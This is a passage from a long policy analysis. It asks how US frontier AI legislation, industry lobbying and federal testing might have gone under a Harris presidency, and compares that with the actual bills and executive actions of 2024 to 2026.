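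The bills offered less help with money. Congress normally funds an agency in two steps, authorizing spending on some purpose and then providing the cash in a separate appropriation. The House bill took only the first step, and it authorized $10 million, the amount the institute already had. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS, in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." The bills would not have paid for any more tests, but Foster was too dismissive, since a body with a statute is harder to abolish and has a better claim in the next budget.

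The Future of Life Institute also complained that 30 staff would be far too few. This is probably too pessimistic, because the Senate bill's hiring section is titled "Expansion of authority to hire critical technical experts," which suggests that the 30 would be specialists hired outside the normal civil service rules, in addition to ordinary staff.

Its objections to the clauses on companies' information are stronger. Under the Senate bill, the institute could have given other agencies only aggregated, anonymized results from confidential material. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security had helped test OpenAI's o1, and the bill made no exception for such cooperation. Each company would probably have had to give those agencies access separately.

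The House clause went further. It would have barred Commerce and state governments from using the institute's findings about a model to regulate the company that made it, even if the institute had found that the model gave useful instructions for making a pathogen and the company released it anyway. The Future of Life Institute called the clause "highly risky." The argument for it is that companies have little reason to volunteer evidence that regulators can use against them, so without this protection the institute might have received fewer models. The protection makes sense for trade secrets and minor faults, but the House bill extended it to the most dangerous findings. The clause would probably not have affected the reporting rule, because companies would have sent those test results to BIS under a different law.

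The Senate committee added amendments that would have made the bill awkward for Harris. One, from Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, required the president to bar federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, such as that AI should be designed equitably. Harris had made biased algorithms a theme of her London speech. To write the institute into law, she would have had to give up part of her agenda on bias or persuade Cruz to drop his amendment.

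### How the bills failed

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its bill in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved its own in September. On 21 October, 66 organizations asked the leaders of both chambers to pass a combined version before the end of the year, in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir; and groups that wanted much stricter laws, such as the Center for AI Policy. Nvidia and xAI did not sign. The signatories wanted an institute focused on research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation," although the Senate bill's list of the institute's functions does not mention unreleased models. The companies' support is weak evidence that they would have accepted regulation, because neither bill placed any duty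 on them.

With little time left for separate votes, the sponsors hoped to attach the measure to the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year, but they started late. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) lists the AI measures already in the House and Senate versions, such as pilot programs for military AI and a security center at the National Security Agency, and the institute's authorization is not among them. Senate leaders had also filed a package of 93 amendments that had their own support and that of both parties and the committees responsible for each subject. If negotiators applied the same standard in the final talks, Cruz's objection would have carried great weight, because his committee was responsible for NIST.

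After the election, supporters in Congress were hopeful at first. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident" at least part of the bill would advance, and Lieu said there was "a reasonable shot." Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had just cosponsored the Senate bill. He argued that the government could not afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts.

Cruz had opposed the bill since the committee stage. Axios reported that he saw it and similar measures as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. At the committee meeting, he had proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, the White House's AI Bill of Rights (a statement of principles from 2022) and anything similar. No other senator supported that amendment. But in December, a few determined opponents were enough to keep a measure out of the defense bill,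 and Cruz and others kept this one out.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, blamed the election. He said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, and that Senate Republicans had then walked away. Schumer had an obvious interest in that account, and Cruz was already opposed before Trump won. But Trump's victory gave other Republicans a good reason to stop negotiating. Young promised to bring the bill back the next year and said he was "happy to call it something else."

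### The Congress Harris would have faced

A simple way to estimate the Congress elected with Harris is a uniform swing, which moves every 2024 result toward the Democrats by the same amount. Harris won 226 electoral votes and needed 270. The three states she lost most narrowly were Wisconsin (by 0.9 percentage points), Michigan (1.4) and Pennsylvania (1.7), and together they would have given her exactly enough:

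226 + 10 + 15 + 19 = 270.

Harris therefore needed a uniform swing of just over 1.7 points on the margin to win, or about 0.9% of voters switching from Trump to her. The table applies that swing to the closest Republican victories in Congress.

| Seat | Republican margin, in points | Winner after the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, Pennsylvania | 0.2 | Democrat |
| Senate, Ohio | 3.6 | Republican |
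| House, Iowa 1st | 0.2 | Democrat |
| House, Colorado 8th | 0.7 | Democrat |
| House, Pennsylvania 7th | 1.0 | Democrat |
| House, Pennsylvania 10th | 1.3 | Democrat |
| House, Pennsylvania 8th | 1.6 | Democrat |
| House, Nebraska 2nd | 1.8 | Republican |

The Republican majority in the Senate shrinks from 53–47 to 52–48, and the House changes from a 220–215 Republican majority to a 220–215 Democratic one.

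Republicans would very likely have won the Senate even if Harris had won the presidency. To reach 50 seats and have Vice President Tim Walz break ties, Democrats would also have needed to win Ohio and a third seat, such as Montana. They lost Montana by about seven points, and a swing large enough to win it would have been a landslide.

The House result is much less certain, because Democrats needed three more seats and the third closest had a margin of 1.0 points. If their House candidates had gained only half as much as Harris, they would have won two of those seats and Republicans would have kept control by 218 to 217. But a gain limited to Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania could have been enough, because three Pennsylvania seats would have given Democrats a 218 to 217 majority. A narrow Democratic House is more likely than not, though still speculative.

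A Democratic House would have helped Harris get more money for the institute and could have passed a bill to establish it. The Senate would have been the main obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, so with 48 Democrats she would have needed 12 Republicans. Three Republicans, Young, Rounds and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had signed on to the 2024 bill, which would have left her nine votes short. Lists of sponsors understate support. Cruz's isolation over the moratorium also suggests that many Republicans had no strong objection to the institute, but they would have had to vote for something a Democratic president wanted.

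Cruz could also have blocked the bill, because as chairman from January 2025 he would have decided which bills his committee considered. He won reelection by more than eight points, so the swing would not have unseated him. John Thune, the new majority leader, could have taken a bill straight to the Senate floor. Thune had worked on AI legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but he would have had little reason to overrule a Republican chairman to help Harris.

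Senate Republicans could also have used confirmations to put pressure on Harris. Confirmation takes a simple majority, so she would have needed two Republicans and Walz's tie-breaking vote. Cruz's committee would have questioned her nominees for commerce secretary and director of NIST, and he could have asked them to drop the reporting rule or limit the institute's work. Harris could have partly avoided this by keeping officials confirmed under Biden, who would not have needed another vote. The institute's director did not need Senate confirmation, so delays over appointments would have threatened the two unfinished Commerce rules more than the institute.

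### December 2024 after a Harris victory

Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, so after he won, Republicans could wait for him to do that instead of passing the bill. If Harris had won, the institute would have continued whether or not Congress acted. Republicans who feared that it would become a regulator could have restrained it only by law, and the House bill contained most of what they might have wanted: no enforcement powers, a ban on using companies' information against them, and an expiry date. If House Republicans had also been about to lose their majority, they would have had reason to hurry, because December would have been Obernolte and Johnson's last chance to set the bill's terms.

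Democrats would have been in the opposite position. NOTUS presented the push for the bill as a response to Trump's threat to the order. With Harris elected, the institute would have been safe until at least January 2029, and many Democrats would have seen no need to accept the House limits to protect it. They would have had one reason to act quickly, because they were about to lose the Senate and Cruz would then chair the Commerce Committee.

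Cruz would have gained from delay for the same reason. He could have blocked the measure in December and rewritten it as chairman in January, or refused any deal. He seems unlikely to have given a new Democratic president an early success on a bill he had opposed before the election. More Republicans might also have joined him after a second straight presidential loss, because cooperating with Harris would have been unpopular with their voters.

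The bill would probably still have failed in December 2024, though its chances would have been somewhat better than in reality. This is speculative. If Congress had passed a version, it would most likely have looked like the House bill, because Republicans would have demanded the limits in exchange for their votes. Harris would then have had a permanent institute, or at least a six-year one, whose findings the government could not use for regulation. A president who hoped to move from voluntary testing to binding rules might reasonably have preferred to keep the existing institute and wait.

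### The bills of 2026

The later history of these bills helps show how much depended on who was president. In February 2026 Young and Cantwell revived their bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. The new version would authorize the institute under the Trump administration's name for it, CAISI, to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. The name change removed the word "safety" and the connection with Biden, which had been central to Cruz's public case against the original. The bill had not become law by December.

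In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would write existing federal programs into law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk and protecting model weights, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

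In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Obernolte and Trahan partly gave way on 23 July, when they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. It would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. According to Trahan's office, that change won Public Knowledge's support.

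The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would register developers, receive reports of serious incidents and license outside auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans and on the auditors. Unlike either of the 2024 bills, the act would require outside checks on the leading companies and create an official with power to make rules for them. The bill, whose lead sponsor is a Republican, goes well beyond anything Harris promised in her campaign.

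Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no safety bill had "a critical mass of support." In the Senate, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating over the bill she had been writing with Thune. The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

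Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026), and their leaders began competing over AI policy. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado called for a Senate committee devoted to AI and a strong system of third-party evaluation, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed, according to the Associated Press (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

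The table gives the position in early December 2026. None of these proposals had become law.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Young, Cantwell) | Authorizes CAISI; voluntary standards | Reintroduced in February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Duties on large developers; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Draft of June 2026; frontier provisions moved to the FRONTIER Act |
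| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | Introduced in July 2026; no House vote by mid-September |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Details unpublished in September | Talks stalled in late September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy program to test advanced AI | Short of the support needed for a floor vote in September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | "Kill switch" for powerful models; federal power to order shutdowns | Short of the support needed for a floor vote in September |
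| Cantwell framework | Federal role in testing | Principles released in October 2026 |
| Van Hollen plan | Mandatory independent evaluations | Proposed in November 2026 for the next Congress |

Any bill in the table that Congress has introduced but not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. A Republican who voted for the FRONTIER Act would have been defying the party's leader. Republicans would not have faced that pressure under Harris, and she might have signed a bill that Trump would have vetoed.

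But several of the obstacles had little to do with Trump. Cruz would have chaired the Commerce Committee whoever won the presidency, and Democrats disagreed about overriding state laws. Cantwell opposed a weak federal standard that displaced stronger state ones, while Trahan was willing to trade some state authority for a national law. Young's bill is the best evidence, because it placed no requirements on companies, had support in both parties and had already been renamed to satisfy its critics. If it could not pass when a Republican president's own officials were running the institute, it would have had a hard time passing at Harris's request. Congress would therefore probably have passed no major frontier AI law by the end of 2026, though it might have attached a modest bill to one of the annual defense bills.

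The next Congress is a poor guide to what Harris could have achieved. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Even that many seats probably depended on Trump being in office. Since the Second World War, the president's party has gained House seats in only two midterm elections, in 1998 and 2002. Under Harris, this pattern would have worked against Democrats, and any narrow House majority that came in with her in January 2025 would probably have been gone two years later.

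## Industry pressure on a Harris administration

Congress would probably have given Harris no new powers over frontier AI, so companies would have concentrated on influencing how her officials used the existing ones. Their interests differed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, venture firms own shares in startups, and Meta in 2024 let anyone download its models. A requirement that means a few weeks of paperwork for one of these companies can threaten another's main business.

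### What each part of the industry wanted

Among the leading developers, OpenAI changed its position the most. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability level, with outside testing before release. By August 2024, in a letter opposing the California safety bill SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that regulation of frontier models should be left to the federal government. It endorsed Biden's order and the Senate bill on the AI Safety Institute, neither of which would have required a license.

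In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for protection from "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, described to Insurance Journal (2025) a possible trade in which companies that voluntarily let the institute review their models would get protection from liability and from state bills. Two months later, Altman told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune contrasted this hearing with his 2023 appearance.

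OpenAI would very likely have asked Harris for a federal override of state AI laws, as it asked the Trump administration in 2025, and offered more on safety in return. It had already complained about a "patchwork of state laws" in August 2024, when Harris was the Democratic nominee. The 2025 request is an imperfect guide to what OpenAI would have told her, because companies write for their audience. Lehane (2025) began the submission with a quotation from Trump about American dominance. Google also asked for a federal override in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

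Anthropic was more open to binding rules. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It wanted companies to publish safety plans and to face legal liability if weak plans led to a catastrophe. It was wary of officials prescribing methods or suing before any harm had occurred, though it thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

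Cloud and chip companies did business with each other, but their policy interests sometimes conflicted. In 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had supported licenses for the most capable models and customer checks by cloud providers. Microsoft and Nvidia both disliked the diffusion rule's caps, but they disagreed in late 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Microsoft supported the bill because it needed chips, while Nvidia opposed it because it wanted to sell worldwide.

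Venture investors mainly wanted to prevent rules on how companies build models. NetChoice (2024), a trade association that shared this view, objected that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also opposed the bill, and by 2026 they were funding a campaign for a single, light national law that would override state laws. Their tactics had changed more than their aims, since a weak federal law can protect startups better than no federal law if states are passing strict ones.

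Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, worried about liability for what other people did with their work. The AI Alliance, a group whose founders include Meta and IBM, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would place undue burdens on open development. In 2025 it asked the Trump administration to prioritize open models in the government's own use of AI. Meta became more cautious, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Harris would have had little reason to fight these developers, because Biden's Commerce Department had already recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

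### How companies could press a Democratic administration

The formal comment period on the reporting rule closed before the election, but companies would have had another chance to change the text during White House review, when any outside group can ask for a meeting. Officials mostly listen at these meetings, and they publish the names of those who attend. A large company can bring lawyers and economists to propose replacement wording. The obvious targets were the rule's open-ended questions about risk and the insecure email address for notices.

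A company that did not want to sue the government itself could have let a trade association sue instead. NetChoice, whose members included Google and Meta, had brought one of the two California cases on compelled speech. This makes a lawsuit against the reporting rule somewhat more likely than we would expect from the companies' own interests, although NetChoice would have needed members willing to support it.

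Appropriations riders, clauses in spending bills that forbid an agency to use its money for some purpose, would have been a greater danger. In December 2015, as part of a deal to keep the government open, President Obama signed a budget with a rider that stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from finishing a rule on companies' political spending. Harris would have faced a Republican Senate in every budget negotiation, and a one-sentence rider could have stopped BIS from spending any money on quarterly reports.

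Companies can also influence who gets government jobs, and they hire officials who leave. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, who had led technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, both joined Anthropic in 2025. Under Harris they might have stayed in government. Officials who expect to work in the industry later may treat it gently, but they also tend to understand it, and the institute needed that knowledge because it had only a few dozen employees.

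### Harris's donors

Harris comes from the San Francisco Bay Area and had raised money there throughout her career. Nover notes in *What Kamala Harris means for AI* that Harris took donations from many of Silicon Valley's top donors while pursuing technology companies over privacy and nonconsensual sexual images. In the summer of 2024, more than 100 venture capitalists pledged to vote for her. Her brother-in-law, Tony West, took leave as Uber's chief legal officer to advise the campaign.

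The demands that became public mostly concerned other subjects, and none from a donor concerned the reporting duty or the AI Safety Institute. Reid Hoffman, a large donor who sat on Microsoft's board and had cofounded an AI company, said he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, Biden's antitrust enforcer at the Federal Trade Commission. Horowitz, who had backed Trump in July, told his staff in October that he would give money to groups supporting Harris, an old friend. He wrote that conversations with her team had encouraged him about her technology policy, but that his firm would not change its position because she had not announced a policy.

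Donors also disagreed with one another. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and one of the Democrats' largest donors, had spent years funding research on AI's dangers and would have wanted Harris to keep the institute.

Her record on taxes suggests how she might have given way. Biden had proposed taxing the capital gains of people with incomes above $1 million at 39.6%, which many wealthy supporters disliked. In September 2024 Harris proposed 28%, still above the existing 20%. If she had treated AI the same way, she would have kept the reporting rule but asked companies fewer questions. This is speculative, because a tax rate is much easier to compromise on than a safety rule.

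### SB 1047 as a test case

The best evidence on how Democrats responded to this kind of pressure comes from California. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed both chambers of the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required their developers to:

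- write a safety plan before training, publish a redacted copy and be able to shut the model down;
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

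Operators of large clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train such a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the $140 million training run in the earlier example, the maximum fine would have been $14 million, or $42 million for a repeat violation, compared with $10,000 under the federal reporting rule.

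Google, Meta, OpenAI and many venture investors opposed the bill. Meta said the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worried that it would harm open-source developers. Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, backed the bill.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), they argued that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while neglecting deepfakes and disinformation. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

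These members would have mattered to Harris. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handled the bill to establish the institute, and she would probably have chaired the committee in a Democratic House. Six of the eight returned to Congress in January 2025. If Democrats had held a majority of 220 to 215, any three of the six could have defeated a bill by voting with a united Republican Party. But they had objected partly to a state acting alone. After the veto, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quoted her as saying that the issue "should be handled at the federal level".

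Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could create a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but rejected the view that the state should wait for a catastrophe or leave regulation entirely to the federal government.

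His first argument has held up, because the bill's original threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A state agency could have lowered the operation count, but the $100 million minimum was fixed in the bill's text and would still have excluded a $14 million run of 10^25 operations. This weakness was a good reason to amend the bill rather than have no law, since the largest models posed risks too.

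Two differences between a president's position and Newsom's would have made Harris less likely to give in. Companies threatened to leave California, but leaving the United States is much harder. Newsom could also cite the AI Safety Institute's work as a reason to wait, whereas Harris would have been responsible for that work herself. On the other hand, she had many of the same donors and allies, and Newsom vetoed a bill that his own party had passed easily. Harris would have had to persuade Republicans to get a bill to her desk.

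In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom, a Democrat close to the industry, had rejected a bill that could keep a model off the market but accepted one that required disclosure. The reporting rule and the cloud rule also required disclosure, so his record is evidence that Harris would have finished them in some form rather than abandoned them.

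### Political committees in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and investors began spending heavily on federal elections after Trump took office. They used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Together they spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

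| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

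*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to Public First and barred the group from spending it on elections. Meta set up its own committees for state races.

Bores, a state legislator, had helped write New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly below the sum of Stan's figures. That was 42% of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

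In the general election, both networks largely avoided close races, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October, as voters turned against data centers and worried about jobs. Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but the results are weak evidence for that because Republicans did badly across the country. Under Harris, the midterms would probably have favored Republicans, and the same spending might have looked successful.

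The AI industry's election spending would probably have started somewhat sooner under Harris. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The month before, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, a vote that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) cited in a letter opposing a second attempt. Investors turned to elections after a friendly government had failed to deliver what they wanted. Under Harris, they would have expected less from Washington and would have had two federal rules to oppose. They also had an example to follow in the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. But an earlier start is speculative, because some companies might have held back to protect their access to a new president. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future and would presumably have followed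 it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

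Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, but only to define the risks that developers have to plan for, which Anthropic's draft also did.

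Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could use up Congress's best chance to pass a strong law. He added that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Courts might take the draft's single narrow ground for blocking a model as a sign that Congress did not want officials to use broader powers, such as emergency powers. The payment rule also had a weakness, because a developer unhappy with one evaluator's findings could hire another the next year.

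Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional staff had wanted to see the company's published proposals in the form of a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices and that the text left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so lawmakers would treat the text as a starting point. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned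 AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Whoever writes the first draft decides which points the other side must work to change. Lawmakers can also use a draft from the developer with the strongest reputation for safety to estimate how much regulation the rest of the industry will call extreme. Anthropic had become stricter on one point, though. In 2024 it was uneasy about court orders before any harm had occurred, but its own bill now allowed them within narrow limits.

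Harris would have been especially open to this kind of influence because she had negotiated the 2023 commitments with chief executives, and her officials would have depended on the same companies for technical advice. Anthropic and OpenAI would have gained more by suggesting wording to her than by attacking her publicly.

### What companies would have accepted, weakened or fought

The table gives the companies' likely response to each instrument. Each is inferred from the companies' statements and interests, except the response to lower thresholds, which is speculative.

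| Instrument | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by the institute | Accept | Companies had already agreed to it, and it could strengthen their case against state laws |
| Codification of the institute | Accept | Leading developers endorsed it in 2024; it placed no duties on them |
| Reporting rule | Weaken | Low cost, but companies would want narrower questions and secure storage |
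| A reporting threshold of 10^25 | Weaken; some investors would fight | It would reach more startups as computing became cheaper |
| Cloud rule: reports on training runs | Accept, with changes | Few customers train models that large |
| Cloud rule: identity checks on all foreign customers | Weaken | Costly, and could drive customers to foreign providers |
| Worldwide caps on chip exports | Nvidia would fight; Microsoft would weaken; Anthropic would support | The caps limited sales and overseas data centers, but also foreign rivals |
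| Compulsory testing or power to delay a release | Most would fight | Delay costs sales; some might accept narrow powers in exchange for an override of state laws |

The exchange in the last row would have given Harris her best chance of getting industry support for a binding law, but it would also have reopened the Democrats' disagreement over state laws.

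## What the US government did from 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal requirements on frontier developers and trying to stop the states from adding their own. In 2026, after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking, the administration became much more involved. That June it restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Biden administration had never tried to do.

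### What Trump dropped and kept in 2025

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, developers no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and test results. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration called the requirement overly burdensome. Commerce could still survey industry under the Defense Production Act, but it was no longer instructed to survey AI companies, and it never finished the reporting rule. The revocation was the sharpest break with Biden's program in 2025, because the reporting duty was the only binding federal requirement on frontier model developers.

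Trump kept the voluntary side of the program. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he gave CAISI much the same work as the institute, making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and to oppose foreign regulation of American companies. His instructions left out the privacy and civil rights testing that Biden's National Security Memorandum had allowed.

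The administration's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations aimed to speed up data center construction, promote exports of American AI and remove regulations. On frontier models, it recommended that CAISI evaluate risks to national security with developers, study Chinese models and hire more experts. Biden's memorandum had ordered much the same testing and given each agency a deadline, but the plan set no deadlines. The plan also recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risk.

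### The drive to override state laws

Trump's policy included an attempt to override state AI laws, which Biden's program did not. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could pass by a simple majority under the special rules for budget bills. State officials from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

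On 11 December Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and giving Commerce 90 days to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband funding. He also asked two regulatory agencies to consider federal standards that might override state laws, and told his aides to draft a bill for Congress that would leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

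A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law, and there was very little federal law on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, so in early 2026 the main US legal requirement for frontier developers to publish their safety plans was a state law.

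### Mythos and the May agreements

The turn toward closer federal involvement began with Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 the company shared it only with selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws, The Information reported. Anthropic later wrote that only the most skilled human experts could match the next version, Mythos 5, at this work. The company was already in conflict with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

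On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allowed tests before and after release and in classified settings. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies could take part through a task force the institute had set up in November 2024.

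By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024, much faster than would be expected from a $10 million budget at British costs per model. But the figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include tests of models already on the market, and one model may account for several evaluations.

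The May agreements kept and largely completed what Biden's officials had started. Those officials had wanted access to every leading developer's models and the ability to test them in classified facilities. CAISI now had both, except that NIST's announcement did not mention Meta.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after weeks of infighting over how strict and compulsory the testing should be. Most of the order concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. For example, it created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process for releasing the most capable models.

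The text in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) leaves many details open, but the main steps are clear. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its first outside users on 1 October:

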